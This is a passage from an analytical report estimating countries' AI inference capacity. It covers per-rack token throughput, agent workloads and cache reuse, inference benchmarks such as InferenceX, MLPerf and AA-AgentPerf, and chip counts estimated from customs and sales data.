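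With eight input tokens for each output token, only a ninth of the 12,576 tokens per second per chip are output. That is about 1,400 per chip, or 101,000 per rack, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Speculative decoding, which the test didn't use, might have doubled the result. But the measured system may not have met Epoch AI's minimum speed per user, because SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* defines that speed from the moment the answer starts, whereas Epoch AI also counts the wait before it.

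The figure of 400,000 tokens per second per rack therefore seems safer as an estimate of what good engineering might achieve than of what racks deliver today. If all 48,000 racks produced 101,000 tokens per second each, the total for short requests would be 4.8 billion tokens per second instead of 20 billion.

SemiAnalysis lists 4,594 tokens per second for each GB200 and 5,601 for each GB300 running Kimi K2.6, and the same adjustment applies to these figures. The 5,000 tokens per second assumed for each of the hypothetical country's newer chips is realistic only if it counts both input and output. At the same eight-to-one ratio of input to output, the country's total of 378 million tokens per second would include about 42 million output tokens.

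### How much the workload matters

The table below shows Epoch AI's calibrated results for the three profiles. The last column adds the input tokens that the chips would process at the same time.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

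The fortyfold drop, with the same chips, model and speed floor, is larger than the effect of most plausible errors in the chip count. A country could double its racks and still produce fewer tokens if its users moved from short questions to long documents.

Much of the drop happens because each output token comes with more input. Capacity falls less than threefold when measured in all tokens processed, so counting both input and output gives a much more stable estimate of a country's capacity than counting output alone.

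The rest of the drop comes from attention. When the input grows 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the time spent on arithmetic for the weights also grows 16-fold, from about 0.7 to 11 milliseconds per user. But attention relates every token to all earlier ones, so its time grows with the square of the length, or 256-fold, from roughly 0.3 to 75 milliseconds. This crude scaling exaggerates the total drop somewhat, but it explains why arithmetic becomes the limit at fewer users when requests are long. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI finds that output stops rising at about 130 users per rack instead of 870.

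### Agents that reuse their input

The 500 million figure is probably too low for AI agents, even though Epoch AI chose the long profiles to represent them. An agent works in many turns, and each turn's input repeats nearly everything from the turn before. If the chips keep the KV cache, they only need to process the new part.

SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* uses 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,016 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, reports that more than 96% of the input in these sessions can come from the cache, which leaves roughly 13 new input tokens for each output token, not far from the 8 in Epoch AI's general profile. Without the cache, the load would be much heavier than in Epoch AI's longest profile.

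In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models of about 30 billion weights on a server with two H100s. The tasks came from five benchmarks in areas such as software engineering and data analysis. With 84.6–99.5% of input tokens coming from the cache, decode took 91.0–98.6% of the models' running time.

A 96% reuse rate would cut the prefill arithmetic in Epoch AI's longest profile by more than 90%. The rack would still have to read about 4.5 gigabytes of cache for each user at every step. Over 1,000 steps, these reads take about 8 milliseconds per user at rated bandwidth, or 26 milliseconds at the 30% of rated bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice. Memory bandwidth would then limit output, which would be several times higher than 500 million tokens per second. Epoch AI describes long coding requests as especially dependent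 on memory, which is right for agents that reuse their input but doesn't match its own single-exchange profile, in which attention arithmetic dominates.

Reusing caches also requires memory to store them. A GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each, and an agent's cache takes up memory even while the agent waits for a program to finish. Yuan and colleagues warn that many agents running at once can exceed the available memory. The operator then has to move caches elsewhere or recompute them by processing the long inputs again. The true number of tokens per second for agents therefore depends on how well operators manage memory, which can't be determined from chip specifications.

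### Speed per user and cost per token

Epoch AI fixes a minimum speed and looks for the highest output. In another Epoch paper, Erdil examines how the cost per token changes as an operator offers users more speed. The two questions are closely related because, if a chip costs a fixed amount per hour, the cost per token is inversely proportional to the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour.

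In the simplest case, a single chip runs a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, and requests are short. Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time when the number of users is:

> Best batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.3 terabytes per second. With two bytes per weight, the best batch is therefore about 300 users for a model of any size, because the number of weights cancels out. With fewer users, the chip produces fewer tokens per second, and each user's tokens arrive no sooner.

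An operator who wants to offer more speed can divide the model among several chips. Each then has less to read and calculate, but the chips have to combine their partial results about four times per layer. Every exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds on Nvidia's hardware, and longer as more chips take part. For a model with 80 layers, this alone comes to more than 2 milliseconds per token. Beyond some number of chips, the added communication takes more time than the division of work saves. Erdil's full model therefore adds a term to the rule that Epoch AI used:

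> Time per token = communication and start-up delays + the larger of (reading time) and (arithmetic time)

Erdil assumes that chips can sustain 70% of their rated arithmetic speed and 75% of their rated bandwidth. Epoch AI's figures are 65% and 30%. The bandwidth figures differ partly because Erdil counts communication between chips separately, while Epoch AI includes it in its 30%.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion weights, output per chip can fall sharply when each user is served faster. With 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, eight H100s can serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, or about 440 tokens per second per chip. This costs $1.31 per million tokens if an H100 costs $2 an hour. The highest speed Erdil finds for the same model is 122 tokens per second, but that takes 48 chips serving a single user, or 2.5 tokens per second per chip. Doubling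 the speed this way cuts output per chip by a factor of more than 170, though no one would run all of a country's chips like this.

Larger models are also harder to serve quickly. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's attainable speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of weights. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion weights, the rule gives 135 for one with 70 billion and 56 for one with 405 billion. These speeds are consistent with what the leading providers using Nvidia chips offered in 2024.

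Erdil didn't fit the model to data, so its agreement with the market is decent evidence for this kind of calculation. However, one provider served Llama 3 70B at a combination of speed and price that the model ruled out until Erdil assumed that the provider was using speculative decoding. The assumption is reasonable, but an outsider can't easily tell whether such a mismatch comes from clever engineering or an error in the model.

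### What the calculations cannot show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models. This is one of the larger unknowns in the calculation, because architecture affects how much cache the chips have to read for each user. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token of text. DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same compressed attention as Kimi K2.6, needs about 60 kilobytes, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 35 kilobytes for Kimi K2.6. With 100,000 tokens of text, the chips would have to read 36 gigabytes per user at every step for Mistral Large 2 and 3.5 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6.

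Epoch AI tries to use prices to judge how representative Kimi K2.6 is. Kimi's developer charged $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Assuming that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's developer sells nearly at cost, Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. If so, the same chips would produce fewer tokens of GPT-5.5, though each token would come from a better model.

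The calculation also doesn't measure how well operators run their machines. It assumes that every rack is working, always has enough users and runs good software. Software alone can make a large difference. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, 24 GB200 chips replayed coding sessions with about 200,000 tokens of context. Better request routing, speculative decoding, better cache handling and separate chips for prefill and decode together roughly tripled the output per chip.

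The total also leaves out the roughly 60% of world computing power that isn't in GB200 or GB300 racks. Scaling up in proportion to FLOP/s would raise it from 20 billion output tokens per second to 50 billion, which is probably too high. Nvidia's B200 belongs to the same generation as the GB200 but comes in servers of eight chips, with much slower connections between servers. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K2.5, the B200 peaked at 4,021 input and output tokens per second per chip, compared with 12,587 for the GB200. The gap was much smaller in the August 2026 results for Kimi K2.6, where the B200 reached 3,449 and the GB200 4,594 when each user received 50 tokens per second, so no single conversion factor works for every case.

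Epoch AI assumes that every chip serves users, and its sales totals don't show which country the chips are in. A national estimate therefore needs other evidence for the country's share of the racks, the fraction of those that are available and the fraction of available racks that serve users. If a country had a tenth of both types of rack, with 90% of them available and 60% of those serving users, its share of Epoch AI's estimate would be about 1.1 billion output tokens per second for short requests and 27 million for the longest ones.

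*Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates a national figure more directly, by dividing the electricity available for AI in the United States by an assumed 0.0005 watt-hours (1.8 joules) per token. The lower of its two capacity figures is 1.3 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or about 4 billion per second. The paper also assumes that all AI electricity goes to inference. Its assumption about energy per token is even weaker, because the energy used varies so much with the speed users get. SemiAnalysis' results for GB200s running the Kimi models imply about 0.2 joules per token at 64 tokens per second per user and 2.6 joules at 141, counting both input and output tokens.

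Some of these uncertainties cancel out in comparisons. If two countries have the same mix of chips and use them in the same way, an error in the assumed model or workload doesn't change the ratio between their outputs. This doesn't hold when their chips differ. Before calibration, Epoch AI's totals imply that a GB300 rack produces about 1.5 times as much as a GB200 rack on short requests, in line with its faster arithmetic. On work limited by memory bandwidth, the two would be about equal. A country with only GB300s could therefore be about 50% ahead of a country with the same number of GB200s, or level with it, depending on the workload the analyst chose.

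## Benchmark tests of chips serving models

Tests on real racks can settle some questions that calculation leaves open, such as whether a GB300 outperforms a GB200 by 50% or only matches it. SemiAnalysis found the GB300 22% ahead on short requests to Kimi K2.6. In a test with coding agents on GLM 5.3, an open model with 744 billion weights, SemiAnalysis lists 16,586 for the GB300 and 14,234 for the GB200, a lead of 17%. The two chips have equal memory bandwidth, and both results are closer to that 1:1 ratio than to the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds.

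### How the tests measure throughput

A benchmark program simulates many users by sending requests to a server running a real model. It keeps a set number of requests open at once (the concurrency) and records when each token comes back. Throughput per chip is the number of tokens divided by the length of the test and the number of chips. The program also records how long each user waits for the first token and how fast the rest arrive. The testers then repeat the run with more users.

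The same system can produce very different results depending on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLPerf Endpoints, a test that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in November 2026. With five requests at a time, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system produced 804 output tokens per second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times higher, at 48,929 tokens per second, but each request got only 32, a fifth as many. A tenth of the requests also waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

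Testers therefore plot throughput against speed per user and compare chips at the same speed. The result can depend entirely on the speed they choose. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that at 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 in a 72-chip rack had almost three times the throughput of a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130, the GB200 had almost no advantage, because each system served so few users that eight chips could handle the work.

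Another way to deal with the trade-off is to measure goodput, the rate of requests that meet fixed limits on waiting time and speed. As load increases, goodput eventually peaks and falls, even if throughput is still rising, because more requests miss the limits. Goodput is the right measure for a national output rate with a speed floor, and an analyst can estimate it from a throughput curve at the chosen speed.

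### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis launched its benchmark in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explained in *InferenceMAX™* that they test continuously because a single test soon goes out of date, since new chips bring a jump in performance every year but software improves every day. The tests originally ran every night, but there are now too many combinations of chip, model and software, so SemiAnalysis reruns a test when something in it changes, such as a driver or software release.

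The basic tests use requests of fixed length: 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, 1,000 in and 8,000 out, or 8,000 in and 1,000 out. The hardware includes Nvidia chips from the A100, which is older than the H100, to Vera Rubin, along with three AMD chips, Google's TPU7x and OpenAI's Jalapeño. All the models are open. By August 2026 the full set of tests used more than 1,000 chips and drew about two megawatts, according to Quilici and colleagues.

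Anyone can inspect the settings and logs behind each point on the curves, and rerun the test on the same hardware. This is a major strength, since vendors' own figures often come without the settings needed to check them. SemiAnalysis also mostly uses publicly released software instead of versions vendors built for the benchmark. But Nvidia and AMD supplied hardware, and their engineers helped tune the configurations. An ordinary data centre may not have that help.

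### Replaying the work of coding agents

SemiAnalysis added AgentX in August 2026 to represent agents that reuse most of their input. It replays 393 Claude Code sessions from the firm's own staff. SemiAnalysis recorded each request's length, timing and overlap with earlier requests, but published none of the text. The benchmark fills in synthetic tokens that overlap in the same way, so a server can reuse its caches as it would with real users.

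Each simulated agent waits for an answer before sending the next request, and pauses where the original agent was using a tool. In 44% of the sessions, the agent also starts subagents, which work in parallel and send bursts of requests. The replay begins between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a session, runs ten more requests to warm up the caches, and then measures for an hour.

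Synthetic text makes speculative decoding hard to benchmark, because the draft model's success depends on how predictable the text is. SemiAnalysis therefore fixes the average number of accepted guesses at a value measured on real coding tasks. That seems sensible, but it makes part of the speed an input to the test rather than a result.

Chips in these tests produce far fewer output tokens than the headline figures, which also count input. The GB300's 16,586 tokens per second are almost entirely input, most of it from the cache. In the median request, only about one token in 320 is output. If that ratio held for all requests, each chip would produce about 50 output tokens per second. The true number is probably somewhat higher because a few requests have very long answers, but it is still far below the 5,600 per chip that Epoch AI calculated for short requests to Kimi K2.6.

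AgentX also shows the importance of memory. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on B200s and B300s. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but it could hold caches for nearly twice as many tokens (43 million against 22 million), because the weights take up the same space on both and all the extra memory is available for caches. With 384 sessions running, the B300s read 91% of the input they needed from the chips' own memory. With 196 sessions, the B200s read only 73% from their own memory and had to fetch more from the host computer's slower memory.

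AgentX's main limitation is that its sessions all come from one company's staff using one coding tool, while a country's users also chat, search and process documents. Because its text is synthetic, AgentX also can't show whether a faster configuration has made the model's answers worse, which requires a separate test.

### Agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures the largest number of agents a system can support at a fixed quality of service. The test replays sessions in which agents fix problems in public code repositories, with up to 200 turns and an average input of about 27,000 tokens. It doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows down the highest number that passes.

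For DeepSeek V4 Pro there are three levels of service:

| Level | Speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Longest wait for the first token, for 95% of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 s |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 s |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 s |

Artificial Analysis took these levels from services that companies sell, so they are a reasonable basis for a speed floor. Its main result is the number of agents per megawatt, which is useful for a country whose AI output is limited by electricity.

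Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Per chip, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4. The GB300 runs 41 times as many agents per chip but only 24 times as many per megawatt, because each GB300 drew about 0.94 kilowatts and each H200 about 0.54.

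Part of that lead may come from tuning. Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration, whereas Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself and warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement.

The megawatts also cover only the accelerators and their memory, not the rest of the server, the network or the cooling. In Nvidia's entry to MLPerf Endpoints, a system of 48 GB300s used 60 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. If that figure applied here, the GB300's result would fall from 61,400 to 46,000 agents per megawatt. Adding the 14% overhead that Clancy and Naugle give for AI data centres would lower it to about 40,000. Multiplying the published figure by a country's data-centre power would then overestimate the number of agents it could run by about 50%.

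### MLPerf and the gains from software

MLCommons also runs MLPerf Inference, the established industry test, about every six months. Companies submit results for their own systems, using models and rules that MLCommons sets. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start and only total throughput matters. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system must stay within limits on delay.

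The tests provide some of the clearest evidence of how much software can change the output of the same machines. Between versions 5.1 and 6.0, the GB300's throughput on the server test with DeepSeek-R1 rose 2.77-fold, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. NVIDIA gives the gain as up to 2.7-fold with the same infrastructure and power, and credits the result to Nebius, a cloud company. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* lists the figures behind it, in tokens per second per chip:

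| Test | Version 5.1 | Version 6.0 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

Between versions 5.1 and 6.0, the GB300's DeepSeek-R1 throughput rose 2.77-fold in the server test and 1.68-fold in the offline test. The server test limits delay, which reduced throughput by half in version 5.1 but by only 18% in version 6.0, so the share of throughput retained under the limits rose 1.65-fold. StorageReview attributes the gains to faster low-level programs on the chips, a more even division of work among the chips, and the option of running prefill and decode on separate chips.

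A gain of this size does not apply to every chip. The GB300 first appeared in version 5.1, when engineers had had little time to work on it. Patel and colleagues found no change in four months for one configuration of the H200, which was already close to its theoretical limit. Lambda, another cloud company, reports a gain of up to 9% between the same two MLPerf rounds for the B200 running a small Llama model. AMD's MI355X, by contrast, went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on Qwen3.5 between February and May 2026, a 19-fold rise that mostly reflects how poor the software was at first. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) traces the rise to three changes to an open-source program.

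For a national estimate, the date of the benchmark matters almost as much as the number of chips, at least for recent hardware. On the DeepSeek-R1 server figures, the estimate for a country with 100,000 GB300s would rise from 291 million to 806 million tokens per second without any new purchases. The country's actual output capacity would rise that much only if its operators installed and configured the software used in the later benchmark.

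Vera Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Inference in version 6.1 (Schilling, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, September 2026). Two months later, MLPerf Endpoints added full curves and long agent sessions. It also checks the model's tool calls against reference answers during the speed test and runs a separate test of coding ability, so a submitter can't simply trade quality for speed.

In the first Endpoints results, NVIDIA (2026) compares Vera Rubin with the GB300 on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, where each user gets at least 50 tokens per second:

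| | Vera Rubin (provisional) | GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per chip. The GB300 system was serving only one request per chip, which suggests that its configuration could barely handle this model at this speed. A lower minimum speed would probably have narrowed the gap. The GB300's 46 output tokens per second per chip is about a third of the 145 implied by Epoch AI's calculation for its longest requests, although Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large as the model in that calculation.

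### The Inference Performance Index

An analyst adding up a country's chips needs a rating for each type. Benchmark results don't provide one directly because they come from different models, speeds and request lengths. Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index as an alternative to FLOP/s because inference can improve much more than FLOP/s suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

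Li's index models chip performance and is not a new set of tests. It holds the workload fixed at agent-style requests and considers three related quantities: the number of requests per chip, the speed of each request and the total throughput per chip. Arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips all limit these quantities. The index then expresses each chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents, as older counts do in H100-equivalents.

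The difference from a FLOP/s ranking is large. By Nexithon Technologies' account of the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. It also has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, which uses the same silicon. Together, these ratios give:

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic, H100 = 1 | Index, H100 = 1 | Index, GB300 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
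| H100 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| B300, in groups of 8 | about 2.5 | about 13 | 0.53 |
| GB300, in groups of 72 | 2.5 | about 25 | 1 |

No single specification of the GB300 is close to 25 times that of the H100. It has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. But the extra memory has a much larger effect than 3.6 times, because a system has to store the model's weights first and can only use the remaining memory to serve users.

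A rough calculation, separate from Li's, illustrates this with Kimi K2.6. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the cache of an agent with 128,000 tokens of context takes up 4.5 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 for caches, enough for about four agents per chip. Eight B300s, which have the same memory per chip as GB300s, would have room for about 50 agents per chip, and a GB300 rack would have room for about 62 per chip. With 3.6 times as much memory, the newer chips can therefore hold 13 to 16 times as many agents, and each reading of the weights serves all the agents in the batch.

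Memory explains little of the gap between the GB300 and the B300. Communication between chips matters more. In a 72-chip rack, fast connections let the operator spread the model's weights over all the chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer of them. In an eight-chip server, each chip has to handle a larger share or wait for data from other servers over a slower network. Wing cites a SemiAnalysis test of DeepSeek R1 in which a B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

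The index could change national comparisons. Suppose one country has 250,000 H100s and another has 100,000 GB300s. The two countries have equal 8-bit FLOP/s, but on the index the first has 10,000 GB300-equivalents and the second has 100,000. The same effect explains why Li's estimate of world inference capacity grew so much faster than arithmetic capacity.

The ratio varies a lot, and 25 is only one value. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. In the earlier fixed-length tests, Patel and colleagues found that the GB300 reached up to 65 times the throughput of an H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. These are maximums, measured at speeds that suit the newer chip. For a small model and short chats, which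 leave plenty of room even in an H100's memory, the ratio should be much closer to 2.5.

The index seems clearly better than FLOP/s for a country whose chips mostly serve large models to agents, but it would exaggerate the advantage of new chips in a country where much of the demand is for small models to answer simple questions. Anyone who uses it for national totals should therefore also report them in FLOP/s, to show how much of the result comes from the index.

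### Chinese chips

The tests provide very little information about chips designed in China, such as Huawei's Ascend series. InferenceX lists no Chinese chip, even though most of the models it runs come from Chinese developers. The first AA-AgentPerf results cover only Nvidia and AMD. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) introduces a publicly funded British benchmark that extends to chips from two smaller companies, Tenstorrent and Cerebras, but both companies are North American.

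Analysts therefore have to calculate the output of Chinese hardware from its specifications, without the independent tests that Epoch AI used to calibrate its estimates for Nvidia's racks. The MI355X shows how much this could matter, because its measured throughput differed 19-fold between February and May while its specifications stayed the same. A calculation that assumes Nvidia's efficiency would greatly overstate Ascend's output if its software is immature for a given model, though the error could be small if Huawei's engineers have tuned it well. The lack of independent tests is especially unfortunate because most readers are interested in how China compares with the United States.

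### From a test rack to a national fleet

A test rack runs one model with a steady supply of requests. AgentX measures it for an hour, while AA-AgentPerf measures each level of load over periods in which every agent has been active for at least 30 seconds. Both tests are long enough to exclude a brief burst of speed, but they don't capture hardware failures, maintenance or a month of changing demand.

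A longer test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius suggests that the equipment around the chips also matters. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s with 512 coding sessions at a time, for eight hours in each configuration. Adding a shared store of fast solid-state drives for the caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold, Nexithon Technologies reports. Without the store, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding it also raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an interest in this result, but memory is so important on AgentX for the same reason. Two countries with identical chips could differ severalfold in agent output because one had bought more storage.

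Differences in chip age are probably the largest problem. Testers and engineers concentrate on new chips, so results for older ones are often poor or missing. For example, SemiAnalysis lists no measurement for the H200 on GLM 5.3. Quilici and colleagues write that the H100 generation performs poorly on Kimi K3 partly because the model is so large and partly because nobody has focused on optimising the software for it. The model doesn't even fit on a single eight-chip B200 server.

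A country with 100,000 GB300s and 200,000 H200s could support about 6 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the AA-AgentPerf figures of 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. The H200s make up two thirds of the chips but would contribute less than 5% of that total. Applying the GB300 figure to all 300,000 chips would give over 17 million agents.

In practice, operators would more likely use the H200s for smaller models, which suit them better. The country would then produce far more tokens than the test implies, but those tokens would come from models of different ability, so the total would need adjusting for quality.

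## Records of the chips and data centres in each country

The estimate of 6 million agents took the numbers of GB300s and H200s as given. For a real country these numbers are hard to find, so analysts estimate them from trade statistics, company accounts, satellite images and news reports. The table below lists the data needed to calculate a country's output rate.

| Data | Best evidence | Known gaps |
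| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips by type | Epoch AI's estimates from customs records and chip sales | Smuggled and stored chips; uncertain prices and product mix |
| Power | Epoch AI's data centre records, from satellite images, permits and company statements | Mostly very large sites; shows what a site could draw, not what it does draw |
| Share available | No national records; Clancy and Naugle assume 40% uptime for inference | The 40% reflects how busy servers are, not how many work |
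| Inference share | Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, about half in 2025 | Few companies disclose enough to estimate it |
| Throughput per chip | SemiAnalysis' benchmark tests | No Chinese chips; well-tuned racks |
| Who uses the chips | Company statements and investigative journalism | Most rental contracts are private |

Public records mainly cover the first two rows, but errors in the other rows matter just as much. If an analyst assumes that 60% of a country's chips serve users and the true share is 40%, the estimated output rate will be 50% too high, even if the customs data are accurate.

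### Customs records and the Taiwanese bottleneck

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory mounts a finished processor next to its memory and wires the two together. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch AI built its AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database released in October 2026, around this fact. Taiwan's export records should therefore list nearly all of the world's new AI hardware by first destination, except for chips that stay in Taiwan.

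Chips are often shipped first to a country that only assembles them into servers. Mexico exported $46.9 billion of servers to the United States in the first five months of 2026 and overtook Taiwan as a supplier in May, according to Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub*. Taiwanese manufacturers are expanding their plants there to assemble servers for large American data centres. Adding up Taiwan's exports by destination would therefore credit Mexico with many chips that run in the United States. An analyst has to track the chips through each country and subtract those it sends on from those it receives.

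Customs categories also make chips hard to count. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, notes that the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3% of the world total. AEI estimates that the country uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so its net imports should be around 15%. The reported figure is lower partly because many chips enter the country inside phones and computers, and customs statistics count them as phones and computers. A count of AI hardware therefore has to include servers as well as loose chips, but the server category also includes machines without AI chips.

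Even a perfect record of values would not show how much computing each dollar bought. The prices below are only a rough guide, because they come from different kinds of source and some cover whole servers while others cover only chips.

| Hardware | Dollars per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's Trainium2, at Amazon's cost | 6,000 | 167,000 |
| Servers in the Supermicro smuggling case, about half with Nvidia B200s | 17,700 | 56,000 |
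| H100s in a smaller smuggling case | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia's H20 | 82,000 | 12,000 |

The figures for the H20 and the two smuggling cases follow from numbers in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export controls, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s. A comparison in dollars would therefore overstate the computing power of China, which bought many H20s, and understate that of the United States, where Amazon runs its own cheap chips. Counting chips also overstates China's share. By 何's account of the explorer, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because many of its chips are weaker models.

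H100-equivalents can understate a country's output capacity. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, slightly more than the H100's. The 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s in China therefore represent roughly 1.5 million chips, with about eight times the combined bandwidth of 220,000 H100s. On decode work limited by bandwidth, they could produce several times as much as 220,000 H100s. Estimating an output rate requires the number of chips of each type, which an analyst may be unable to recover from a dataset that reports only the converted total.

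Customs records miss chips that a country makes and uses itself, which mostly matters for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the explorer as combining customs data with estimates of domestic production. Its figure of about 10% for China since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, includes chips China makes itself. The two kinds of data can overlap. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei built its Ascend chips with imported memory and processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Counting those parts as imports and the finished Ascends as domestic production would count the same computing power twice.

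### From company revenue to chip counts

Sales records offer another way to estimate the world's stock of chips. Most companies don't disclose how many they sell, though Nvidia has been fairly open about the totals for its two main recent generations. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI fills the gaps. For AMD and Nvidia, the calculation is roughly:

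> H100-equivalents = revenue from AI chips × model's share of revenue ÷ price per chip × model's speed relative to an H100

The analyst repeats this for every chip model and adds up the results. AMD said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. If all of that had come from the MI300X, AMD would have sold between 333,000 chips (at $15,000 each) and 500,000 chips (at $10,000 each). Each has about 1.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so the total would be 430,000 to 650,000 H100-equivalents.

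The revenue itself is often uncertain. AMD, for example, reports Instinct sales together with sales of ordinary server processors. For the third quarter of 2025, You and colleagues put the Instinct share at 35–50% in one passage and 40–53% in another. They handle such uncertainty by drawing each input at random from its range many times and reporting the median and spread of the results. This gives a sensible interval if the ranges are right, but it can't correct for a range that excludes the true value.

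Google buys its chips, called TPUs, from the chip company Broadcom, so You and colleagues estimate the number of TPUs from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its managers have said that 65–70% of its AI revenue comes from custom chips. That gives $8–8.5 billion, part of which came from Google. They divide Google's part by a price per TPU, calculated from component costs and an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin.

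You et al. base their estimate of Amazon's chips on its data centres. Two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. You et al. judge that this was about half of all Trainium2s, and so estimate a total of 2 to 3 million, or 1.3 to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI took the 1.3 million from its own data centre records, so agreement between those records and the chip sales data on Amazon would prove very little, because the sales estimate is partly based on the same records.

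The estimates for Huawei come from outside analysts, who disagree. The table converts two of their estimates for 2025 into H100-equivalents, using You and colleagues' ratios of about 0.35 for each Ascend 910B and 0.77 for each 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
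| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

You and colleagues give a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, which excludes the estimate from Bernstein, an investment research firm. They have a decent reason to prefer SemiAnalysis, whose work is much more detailed, but the interval still seems too narrow. They also cite the US Commerce Department's figure of just 200,000 Ascends, and suspect that it covers only chips made without foreign parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also cautions that rated speed may not be a good guide to what Huawei's chips deliver.

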